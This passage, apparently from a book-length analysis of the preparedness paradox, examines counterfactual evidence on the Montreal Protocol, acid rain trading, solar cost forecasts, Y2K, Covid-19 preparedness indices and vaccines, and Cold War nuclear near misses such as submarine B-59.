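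The substitutes arrived largely because of the rules. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had looked for alternatives after 1974 but dropped most of that work around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986 and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if customers had a reason to buy them. Without regulation, customers had no reason to switch, since CFCs were cheap and no one had to pay for the ozone they destroyed.

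Some of the substitutes were still a surprise. Electronics companies had used a CFC to clean circuit boards and expected to have trouble replacing it. They found that a solvent made from orange peel worked, and later that many boards didn't need cleaning if they were soldered differently. The negotiators didn't have to foresee this in 1987, because they could reasonably expect chemists to find something by the deadline.

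### Two simulations without the treaty

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) used a model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another. In one run, nobody regulates ozone-depleting chemicals and production grows by 3 percent a year. The world loses 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Around 2040, the global average drops below the level that scientists use to define the Antarctic ozone hole.

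The loss is sudden over the tropics, where ozone in the lower stratosphere stays fairly steady until about 2053 and then almost disappears within five years. As the simulated climate changes, the air there becomes cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn have more than doubled at northern middle latitudes. One of the team, Richard Stolarski, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Protocol to work as well as it did, and blamed his naivety about politics.

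Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, extended the same idea to the effect of the extra radiation on plants. They used a chain of models to estimate the loss of ozone, then the resulting ultraviolet light at the ground, the damage it does to plants, and the carbon dioxide that the damaged plants fail to absorb. According to Eos, an earth science magazine, plants at the end of the simulation without the treaty take up only 15 percent as much carbon as in the run with it.

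Without the CFC ban, plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century, Nature Asia reported. Young and colleagues calculate that this would add 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and cause 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5°C.

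The plant damage is probably the least certain part of this estimate. Nobody has grown a forest under as much ultraviolet light as the model produces by 2100, so the team extrapolated from experiments with smaller doses. The direct warming from CFCs, which makes up most of the 2.5°C, depends on much better-tested physics.

The climate benefit is also hard to classify. Negotiators in 1987 wanted to protect the ozone layer, so the original treaty's effect on global warming was close to an unanticipated development, although the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had shown in 1975 that CFCs trap heat. In 2016 governments extended the Protocol to limit warming as well, adding hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not harm ozone but do warm the planet.

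### Would people have carried on?

Both teams assumed that CFC use would have grown by 3 percent a year, a figure that UKCEH's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change* gives for the later study. That was a fair guess in 1987, but the most dramatic results depend on growth staying at that rate for most of a century. Over the 78 years from the Protocol to 2065, CFC use would increase tenfold at 3 percent a year but only double at 1 percent.

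The models also assume that nobody reacts to the loss of ozone. In the simulation, a sixth of the world's ozone is gone by 2020, yet people go on buying more CFCs every year until two-thirds is gone. That is hard to believe, because people gave up spray cans in the 1970s when the damage to ozone was still only a theory. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut their CFC emissions earlier and further than the Protocol required, which suggests they would have made some cuts without it.

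So the 67 percent measures how much harm unlimited CFCs could do. It is too high as an estimate of what the treaty prevented, since without this treaty there would probably have been a later one, or separate national bans. But a late ban would have been much worse than an early one, because the two main CFCs stay in the air for about fifty and a hundred years. After an emergency ban in 2030, the damage would have continued for the rest of the century.

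A shorter simulation requires less guesswork about what people would have done. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues found in 2015 that, without the Montreal Protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013, and a true hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011. They also assumed 3 percent growth, but over a quarter of a century that assumption is much less speculative. Even on a cautious reading, the planned response seems to be the main reason this damage was avoided.

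### How the ozone layer is doing

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN's environment programme sponsor an assessment of the ozone layer by the UN's scientific panel every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, scientists expected in the 2022 assessment that, if policies stayed in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says the full version of the latest report will come out at the end of 2026.

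The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, because weather systems that usually break up the cold air over the Antarctic were weak. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, estimates that the hole, which reached 10.5 million square miles, could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. The weather can easily hide a difference of that size, about 10 to 20 percent. The same report, based on work by NASA and NOAA, puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s.

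The planners also made at least one mistake. They exempted chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because they expected only 0.5 percent to leak and use to decline. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), a study published in April found that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent leaks. At that rate, ozone recovery at middle latitudes could come about seven years late. The magazine's new date for recovery is about 2073, while WMO's date for places outside the polar regions is 2040. The length of the delay is more useful than either date, because the two sources presumably measure recovery differently.

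### Chlorine and bromine

Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist who shared the Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, thought humanity had also been extremely lucky. Crutzen (1995), in *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone in much the same way as chlorine but is almost a hundred times as damaging, atom for atom. If refrigerators and spray cans had used bromine compounds instead, he argued, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s. Nobody had thought about what either element would do to the stratosphere before 1974, and chemists would probably not yet have known enough to identify the cause.

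The use of chlorine rather than bromine was only partly luck. Bromine is much scarcer and more expensive, so companies had a good reason to prefer chlorine for a product they sold by the million tons. They did use bromine compounds in fire extinguishers, and the Montreal Protocol now controls those compounds too. But their reason for preferring chlorine had nothing to do with ozone, and it is easy to imagine the cheaper element also being the more destructive one.

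The use of chlorine rather than bromine made the danger develop slowly enough for people to respond, and the response took thirteen years from the first warning to the first treaty. With bromine, time might have run out before the warning came. The success of the planning therefore depended on luck decades earlier. Simulations of a world without the treaty cannot measure that luck, because the runs with and without the treaty both assume chlorine.

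### Acid rain and the price of coal

Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide, which forms acid in the air and comes down in rain. By the 1980s this acid rain had killed the fish in many lakes in the north-eastern United States and eastern Canada. In 1990 Congress passed a law that would eventually cap sulphur dioxide from American power stations at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. The 263 most polluting generating units had to comply from 1995 and most of the others from 2000.

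The government issued allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, and let companies trade them. Suppose one power station can cut a ton for $100 and another would have to spend $500. If the second pays the first $300 to make the cut instead, both are $200 better off and the air is just as clean.

The law cost much less than expected. Before it passed, predicted prices for an allowance ranged from several hundred dollars to $1,500. In 1996 companies could buy one for less than $100.

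Railways had a lot to do with this, although people often credit trading. The Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, has huge deposits of coal with very little sulphur, but it is around a thousand miles from the power stations of the Midwest, and freight made up most of the coal's price there. Congress passed the Staggers Rail Act in 1980 to rescue an industry in which several large companies had gone bankrupt. The act let railways set most of their own rates. A second railway started hauling coal out of the basin in 1984, and the competition pushed rates down.

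Denny Ellerman and Juan-Pablo Montero found in 1998 that emissions had fallen between 1985 and 1993 mostly for reasons unrelated to the new law, chiefly cheaper rail freight for western coal. Curtis Carlson and three colleagues estimated in 2000 that, for power stations that switched to low-sulphur coal, falling coal prices and better technology had more than halved the cost of removing one more ton since 1985. They thought the law had saved money mainly by letting companies choose how to comply, which allowed them to use the cheap coal. Trading itself had contributed much less in the first two years.

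This doesn't mean the railways solved acid rain. The table uses invented figures to separate the railways' effect on cost from their effect on emissions.

| | Expensive western coal | Cheap western coal |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 16 million tons | 14 million tons |
| Cap of 9 million tons | 9 million tons, for $2.1 billion a year | 9 million tons, for $0.75 billion a year |

Cheap coal cuts emissions by two million tons if there is no cap, but under the cap it makes no difference to emissions because companies emit up to the limit either way. It does make compliance cheaper, since companies have five million tons left to cut instead of seven, at $150 a ton instead of $300. The cap cuts emissions by five million tons even when coal is cheap. The railways that made coal cheap therefore help explain why the law was affordable, but the law is the main reason the rain is less acidic.

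In practice, companies could save allowances for later, and in 1995 the units under the cap emitted only 5.3 million of the 8.7 million tons they had allowances for. They could use the saved allowances to emit more in later years, so cheap coal could change when they emitted the sulphur but not the total. Ellerman and his colleagues at MIT also estimated what 1995 emissions would have been without the law, taking the cheaper coal into account. They found that the law had still cut emissions by about four million tons that year, at a cost of about $730 million.

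Cheap coal may also have had a political effect, since companies that can comply easily have less reason to fight a law, but this is much harder to model. Most of the benefit of cutting sulphur dioxide turned out to come from preventing deaths, which Congress had hardly considered. The gas forms fine particles that people breathe in, and economists now value the deaths avoided at tens of billions of dollars a year, far more than the benefit to fish.

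### Forecasts of solar power

Official forecasters overestimated the price of sulphur allowances for a few years, but they underestimated solar power for decades. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, publishes long-range scenarios that governments use for planning. *The Economist* reported in 2024 that in 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. Greenpeace, which many people thought unrealistic, had expected 921 gigawatts by 2030, but capacity had already reached 1,419 gigawatts by the end of 2023.

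Forecasts of cost were no better. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6 percent a year, and none was above 6 percent. The cost actually fell by about 15 percent a year.

| | Annual fall in cost | Cost in 2020, if 2010 is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
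| Upper limit of the projections | 6% | 54 |
| What happened | 15% | 20 |

Year after year, the IEA projected that the world would install about the same amount of solar capacity annually for decades to come, but installations kept rising. The agency's defenders say that its scenarios are not forecasts, since they describe what will happen if governments do only what they have already announced. That makes them conditional predictions, the kind Popper accepted, and governments did go on to announce new policies. This only partly excuses the errors, because an analyst who extended the trend would have done better.

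That trend had been visible for a long time. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time the world's total capacity has doubled. Going from 23 to 1,419 gigawatts takes almost six doublings, which by this rule should cut the price by about 73 percent, but the actual fall was steeper. Forecasting prices with this rule still required predicting how many panels people would buy, which depended on subsidies.

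### Whether anyone planned cheap solar power

In his 2019 book *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, the energy policy researcher Gregory Nemet traces the fall in the price of solar power and argues that no single country could have achieved it. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, made the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and the US space programme bought cells for satellites at prices no one else would pay. After the 1973 oil crisis, the American government paid for research and bought panels in batches, demanding better quality each time, until the Reagan administration cut the budget.

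Japanese companies kept the industry going by putting small cells into calculators, and from 1994 their government subsidised rooftop panels. In 2000 Germany passed a law that guaranteed anyone who installed panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. Demand soon exceeded supply. Chinese companies, some of whose founders and engineers had trained at an Australian university, bought manufacturing equipment from abroad and built factories far larger than any before them.

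In 2018, Goksin Kavlak and two colleagues at MIT modeled why solar panels became cheaper between 1980 and 2012. They estimated how much factors such as the price of silicon and the size of factories had contributed to the fall in cost, and attributed about 60 percent of the fall to policies that helped the market grow. Dividing the credit this way requires judgment, because a company that builds a bigger factory in response to a subsidy may also be using the results of government research.

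So governments paid for an outcome that most official forecasters missed. It can still count as planned, because those forecasters didn't write the German law, and the law's backers wanted to create a market large enough to make solar power cheap. They expected costs to fall, so the law reduced the guaranteed price for power from new panels by 5 percent a year from 2002, but costs fell faster than they expected.

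The rest of solar power's development looks less like a planned response to climate change. The United States and Japan were worried about oil in the 1970s, and the Chinese manufacturers wanted to sell panels. Someone worried about the climate in 1980 would have been right to count their contributions as good luck. Cheap solar power is probably best described as a planned response from about 2000, built on earlier work done for other reasons.

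Subsidies do not reliably make a technology cheap, and people remember solar power because it worked. Governments supported nuclear power with similar hopes, but the cost of building reactors rose in the United States and France.

### How much warming to expect

Nobody has averted dangerous climate change. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C since before the industrial era (Daily Sabah, *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*). In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares those promises with likely emissions. The table, based on Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) and *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), gives UNEP's projections for 2100.

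| UNEP report | If current policies continue | If countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

If countries also met their longer-term targets for reaching net-zero emissions, warming would be about 2.1°C, which is still above the Paris limit.

The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) credited the fall in projected warming from 3.1 to 2.8°C to the spread of solar panels and electric cars. This slightly overstates their effect, because a third of the fall came from a change in UNEP's methods. The outlook under the pledges got worse in 2026. Daily Sabah reported that Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, said this was because the United States had formally left the Paris Agreement and UNEP had revised its figures for past emissions upwards.

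Emissions in 2025 were almost the same as in 2024, at 58.4 billion tonnes. This may not be a peak. Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) explains that emissions from fossil fuels rose slightly, and that the total stayed flat partly because there were fewer wildfires. Cheap solar power has so far added much clean electricity without reducing how much coal, oil and gas the world burns.

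UNEP now considers it impossible to keep warming below 1.5°C or only slightly above it. In its most hopeful scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and has about a 50 percent chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That scenario requires emissions to fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035, but countries' pledges add up to a cut of 11 to 15 percent.

The scenario also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century and storing it permanently. That is roughly eight years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate. UNEP says it is uncertain whether anyone can do this on such a scale. Governments that count on it are relying on a remedy they can't yet supply. Germany did the same with cheap solar power in 2000, but its government paid people to install panels from the start.

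## The millennium bug and Covid-19: comparing the prepared with the unprepared

An engineer who distrusts her model of the town without a levee can look instead at a similar town on the same river that never built one. She no longer has to guess how people would have behaved without a levee, and she can count the flooded houses. Countries can be compared in the same way when some prepare for a danger and others don't. This happened with the millennium bug, a fault that made computers misread dates from the year 2000 onwards, and with Covid-19. Both times, many countries that had prepared very little seemed to do about as well as those that had prepared a lot.

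### How a comparison can mislead

Such a result may mean that preparation was useless, but it can also appear when preparation worked well. The town with the levee probably built it because the town stands on low ground, and it may still flood more often than a town on a hill. A careless comparison would then make levees seem to cause floods, a problem statisticians call confounding. The engineer can correct for it by comparing only towns at the same elevation, provided she knows that elevation matters.

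Preparation can also protect those who did not prepare. If one town builds a dam, the next town downstream also stays dry. Comparing the two towns would then suggest that the dam made no difference, although both would have flooded without it.

The engineer also needs to know which towns actually prepared. If she scores towns from council documents, one with a good flood plan and a badly maintained levee gets a high score. Random errors in the scores tend to make a real benefit of preparation look smaller than it is.

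### Two missing digits

In the 1950s and 1960s computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored only the last two digits of a year. In 2000, a program working out the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Programmers expected the problem to disappear as owners replaced their machines and software, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Relying on general progress was reasonable, but it failed because owners kept old programs running for decades and programmers went on using two digits.

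Planners rarely know as much about a danger in advance as they did about the millennium bug. They knew exactly when it would arrive and that the remedy was to find and repair every faulty date. But they had to search an enormous amount of software, much of it undocumented.

Nobody knows what the search cost. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion, while the research firm Gartner put the figure at $150 to $225 billion. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* gives a worldwide cost of about $300 billion, and a Newsweek journalist estimated $500 billion. Some of this money bought new computers that companies would have needed a few years later anyway.

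Very little went wrong on the day. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), counted hundreds of problems around the world, none of which caused serious disruption. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, paid some bills late. Some credit card companies charged customers twice, a spy satellite system worked badly for a while, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000) adds minor problems at two nuclear reactors in Spain.

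### The countries that did little

The committee had expected a good result in the United States, but the lack of trouble in other countries surprised it. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported that Italy had started its national programme only in January 1999, and that a minister apologised for the delay at the launch. Russia, South Korea and millions of small businesses around the world had also done little to prepare.

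The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) concluded in *The Y2K scare* that most of the spending had been unproductive or at least misdirected. In a blog post that year, *Mini Y2K on the way*, he called the experience of the countries that did almost nothing "clear evidence that the risks were overstated". People who had worked on the repairs saw the same quiet New Year as proof of their success, which is how the preparedness paradox looks to those who did the preparing.

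One reply is that those countries depended less on computers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath*, a trade-press article, makes this point about developing countries and eastern Europe, and adds that people there were more used to coping when things broke. This is the same kind of confounding as in the example of the town on the hill. Lower dependence on computers explains Russia's case fairly well, but not that of Italy, a rich industrial country, or of small businesses in the United States.

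Spillover better explains those. Software companies repaired their products for all their customers, so a firm in Milan that had never thought about the millennium bug could receive the repair in a routine update. Suppose ten countries use the same accounting program and nine press its maker to fix it. The tenth gets the fix without asking. Comparing it with the others would show no benefit from preparing, even if all ten would have lost their accounts if nobody had pressed for the fix.

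Late starters also had an easier job. By 1999 they could use American companies' diagnostic tools and read about other people's mistakes on the internet. The Senate committee thought observers had underestimated how much repair work took place in the last two months of the year. Multinational companies fixed their foreign plants and pushed local suppliers to do the same. Where time ran out, operators set computer clocks back to an earlier year or ran equipment by hand over the New Year.

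Some countries may have kept quiet about their failures. Thirty-two, including Germany and Britain, reported no incidents to the international body collecting reports, although reliable news services had described incidents there. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said that many people abroad were embarrassed about their failures (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Embarrassment could explain missing reports of billing errors, but no government could have hidden a week without electricity.

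The best evidence that people had exaggerated part of the danger comes from tests rather than from comparisons with other countries. Much of the fear about power stations and factories concerned embedded chips, the small computers built into machines such as pumps and valves. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2 to 3 percent of these chips would fail. Testing in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the figure to 0.001 percent. A plant with 10,000 chips would have 200 to 300 failures at the first rate and probably none at the second. Unprepared countries therefore kept their electricity partly because there was much less to repair than analysts had projected.

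The fault in ordinary software was real. A 1998 audit of 100,000 personal computers in Britain found that a quarter could not handle the change of date. Large organisations also ran custom programs that no outside vendor would repair. The British software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) argued in a lecture that heroic work had made the consequences much less severe. He had seen what the engineers found, but people who did the work are not neutral judges of whether it was necessary.

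Small shops could often sensibly wait until something broke. Quiggin notes in *Y2K* that an official American review reached that conclusion about small businesses, even though it praised the programme as a whole. But waiting carried little risk partly because others had not waited. A shopkeeper whose till failed in January 2000 could easily find a programmer, but he would have waited much longer for one if the computers at every bank and tax office had failed that week.

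Repairing large, custom-built systems was probably worthwhile, but much of the money spent on chips and small firms was probably wasted. Nobody can say how much was well spent or how much was wasted. Quiggin points out that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem was or whether cheaper responses would have worked. The countries that did little show that a single country could avoid serious trouble when most others had prepared, but not what would have happened if no one had.

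### Scoring countries for a pandemic

For pandemics, somebody had measured preparation in advance. The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, a few weeks before the first known cases of Covid-19. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it. They gave 195 countries scores from 0 to 100, based on publicly available information, in six categories:

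- preventing new diseases from emerging
- detecting and reporting outbreaks
- responding to them quickly
- treating patients and protecting health workers
- complying with international agreements
- the country's general risk environment, such as how well its government works, how unequal it is and how good its infrastructure is

The last category measures general capacity, while most of the others mix it with specific preparations such as emergency plans. The United States came first and Britain second. Both then had more Covid-19 deaths than many countries with much lower scores.

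*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that the two scores did not correlate with Covid deaths. Other early studies found that better-prepared countries had more deaths. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that the relationship changed over time in Britain and the larger countries of the European Union. Early on, a high score went with a high death rate, with a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from minus 1 to 1. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 the figure was minus 0.55, meaning that a high score went with a low death rate. One plausible reason for the early pattern is that the virus first reached busy, well-connected countries, which tended to have high scores.

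Uneven counting also distorts the comparison. Wealthy countries test more people and record more causes of death, so they look worse than countries that miss most of their cases. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* finds that over the first 700 days of the outbreak, a 10 percent higher index score was associated with an infection count about 15 percent more complete, which made outbreaks in better-prepared countries look larger.

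### The *Lancet* study and trust

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) tried to deal with these faults in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a *Lancet* study of 177 countries up to September 2021. They used estimates that allowed for unreported infections and deaths, and looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of them died, because a country can prevent infections well but treat them badly.

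For each country they calculated what the infection rate would have been with average wealth, climate, population density and altitude. For deaths among the infected they also adjusted for age, body weight, smoking and similar factors. Age alone accounted for almost half the variation in how deadly the virus was. They then tested 28 measures that governments might influence against the adjusted rates. Neither the Global Health Security Index nor a similar evaluation run by the World Health Organization had a meaningful relationship with infections or with deaths among the infected, and nor did the number of hospital beds or other measures of health care.

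Countries with more trust did have fewer infections. If every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, the world would have had 13 percent fewer infections, according to the statistical model. If people everywhere had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do, it would have had 40 percent fewer. Less corruption also went with fewer infections. In richer countries, people who trusted their government and one another were more likely to get vaccinated. Neither trust nor corruption was linked to the share of infected people who died.

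The 40 percent figure depends on trust having caused the difference. Societies with high trust also tend to have less inequality and corruption, and these may be the actual causes. The trust surveys date from 2017 to 2021, so in some countries a good response to Covid may have raised trust rather than the reverse. Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design the study to find causes, and it left about 60 percent of the variation in infections unexplained. Still, people who believe their neighbours will follow the rules have more reason to follow them too.

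### The later studies

A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, found a benefit from preparedness. They used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of Covid deaths it would have had if each age group had died at the American rate. If the American rates imply 10,000 deaths and the country had 15,000 excess deaths, its ratio is 1.5.

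Countries with high scores had slightly more deaths before the adjustment for age and clearly fewer after it, with an age-adjusted correlation of minus 0.39. Among countries of similar income, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

The *Lancet* study had already allowed for age and unreported deaths, using estimates from the same institute, though people sometimes say that this study corrected it by doing so. The results more likely differ because Ledesma and colleagues looked at total deaths. If preparation cuts infections by 10 percent and the death rate among the infected by 10 percent, total deaths fall by 19 percent, which may be detectable when neither of the smaller effects is. The *Lancet* study also adjusted for smoking, air pollution and body weight, which competent governments can improve.

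The benefit also disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their figures with excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They note that those estimates rely more heavily on reported deaths. But in countries without good death records, every estimate comes from a model, and a finding that depends on the choice of model is weak. Several of the team worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, according to the GHS Index website. That doesn't make them wrong, but it gave them a reason to hope for this result.

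*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The relationship mostly disappeared when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately.

This can happen because advanced economies had both higher scores and fewer deaths. A line through all 59 countries would slope downwards even if the score made no difference among countries at the same level of development. The study could also have missed a modest benefit because each group had so few countries. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index indicates a country's broader capacity better than it predicts how the country will do compared with similar ones.

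| Study | Countries | What it measured | Did higher scores go with better results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Infections, and deaths among the infected | No |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess deaths, adjusted for age | Yes |
| The same study, with other estimates of deaths | 183 | Excess deaths, adjusted for age | No |
| Jang and colleagues, all countries together | 59 | Excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 | Yes |
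| The same study, similar economies only | 59 | Excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 | Mostly not |

### Where the vaccines came from

British regulators authorised the first widely used Western vaccine, from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech, on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome. The previous fastest vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years to develop.

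The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use messenger RNA, or mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In early experiments, laboratory-made mRNA caused inflammation because cells reacted to it as they would to an infection. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, showed that they could largely prevent this by replacing one of the molecule's four building blocks with a slightly different version. Karikó wanted patients' cells to make proteins that would treat their illnesses and Weissman was hoping for a vaccine against HIV, so neither was preparing for a new respiratory virus.

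Other researchers were working on coronaviruses. These viruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process, and a vaccine works best if it shows the immune system the earlier shape. By 2013, Barney Graham of the US National Institutes of Health, Jason McLellan and their colleagues had learned how to keep a protein from another respiratory virus in its earlier shape. After a deadly coronavirus called MERS appeared in the Middle East in 2012, they worked on its spike as well, and in 2017 they reported that swapping two of the protein's building blocks for stiffer ones held it in the earlier shape. On 13 January 2020 Moderna and the government scientists settled on a Covid-19 vaccine with the same two changes, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March.

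Governments then paid to speed up vaccine production. In May 2020 the United States launched Operation Warp Speed, which helped companies build up production while trials were still running. It committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna for development and doses, and promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised them. A company spending only its own money would probably have waited for the trial results before making doses it might have to throw away.

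The modified mRNA was therefore close to an unanticipated development, while the stabilised spike was a planned response to related viruses and the purchasing a planned response to this one. But planners had noticed mRNA before 2020. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency awarded Moderna up to $25 million to develop it against infectious diseases, on the grounds that such medicines were quick to redesign.

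The vaccine from CureVac, another German company, offers a rough comparison for the modification. It used the stabilised spike but unmodified mRNA, and its main trial in 2021 found it only 48 percent effective, against about 95 percent for the other two. This comparison is also confounded, because CureVac gave a much smaller dose and ran its trial later, when the virus had changed. CureVac may have had to use the smaller dose because higher doses of unmodified mRNA had unpleasant side effects.

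There would still have been Covid-19 vaccines without mRNA. Britain authorised one from Oxford University and AstraZeneca on 30 December 2020. It used a harmless chimpanzee virus to deliver an unstabilised spike, a method the Oxford team had already tried against MERS. Chinese companies made billions of doses with killed virus, a technique from the nineteenth century. The mRNA vaccines protected people better, but without them vaccination would have started only weeks or months later.

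Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, 63 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. Their model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, much as the ozone models assume that people would have kept buying CFCs. Frightened people would probably have stayed at home more, so the true number is likely to be lower. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that infections were less deadly and estimated that vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024.

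### National plans and shared remedies

Within the Global Health Security Index, measures of general capacity were more strongly associated with fewer deaths than measures of planning were. In the data of Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with deaths, compared with −0.27 for emergency planning and −0.12 for exercises to practise the plan. The United States had the highest overall score but ranked thirtieth among the 57 high-income countries for its general risk environment, and 40 of them had a lower death ratio.

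Part of the trouble was that many plans were for another disease. Britain had prepared for influenza, and in 2024 its official Covid inquiry concluded that the country had planned for the wrong pandemic. New Zealand's plan was for influenza too, but in March 2020 its government switched from trying to slow the virus to trying to eliminate it. New Zealand, Iceland and Australia ended up with some of the lowest death ratios in the world. All three are islands, which makes their borders much easier to close, so their governments don't deserve all the credit. Still, New Zealand's government saw that its plan didn't fit and quickly changed it, and a published plan can't show whether a government is able to do that.

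Specific preparation can still be valuable. The most valuable for Covid was probably the research on coronavirus spikes, but comparing countries can't show its benefit. Canada and Japan gained from the research when they bought the vaccines, just as the firm in Milan gained from a repair that other customers had demanded. National scores can at best show what a country gains from preparations whose benefits stay within its borders, such as its own laboratories and emergency plans.

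But the vaccines did not benefit everyone equally. Rich countries had ordered most of the early doses, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Anyone who could read the 2017 paper had the design of the spike, but vaccinating people took money, factories and working clinics.

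## Nuclear war: near misses, safeguards and the end of the Cold War

Researchers can compare how countries fared in a pandemic, but they can't do the same for nuclear war because no two nuclear-armed countries have fought one. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Governments that have nuclear weapons usually credit deterrence, in which each side holds back because it fears the other's retaliation. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) give luck much of the credit instead. *Too Close for Comfort*, their study for the British think tank Chatham House, describes thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they think somebody nearly used a nuclear weapon. The case for luck depends heavily on a few of these incidents, which people often retell inaccurately.

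### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet submarines left for Cuba carrying nuclear torpedoes. Lewis and colleagues say each boat had three, but the National Security Archive (2022), an American research group that has studied the voyage for twenty years, says each had one. By 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships had found the submarine B-59 and were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. The US government had told the Soviet government about this signal, but the Soviet government hadn't passed this on to the submarine crews.

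Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio interception unit on B-59, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, reacted to the explosions by saying, "We will die, but we will sink them all". According to Orlov's account in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002), Savitsky calmed down after consulting two other officers and brought the boat to the surface. One of those officers was Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade.

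Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four boats, said in a 2012 interview that the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. By his account, American planes and searchlights convinced Savitsky that war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the tower. Arkhipov, who was still in the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking and called Savitsky back. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

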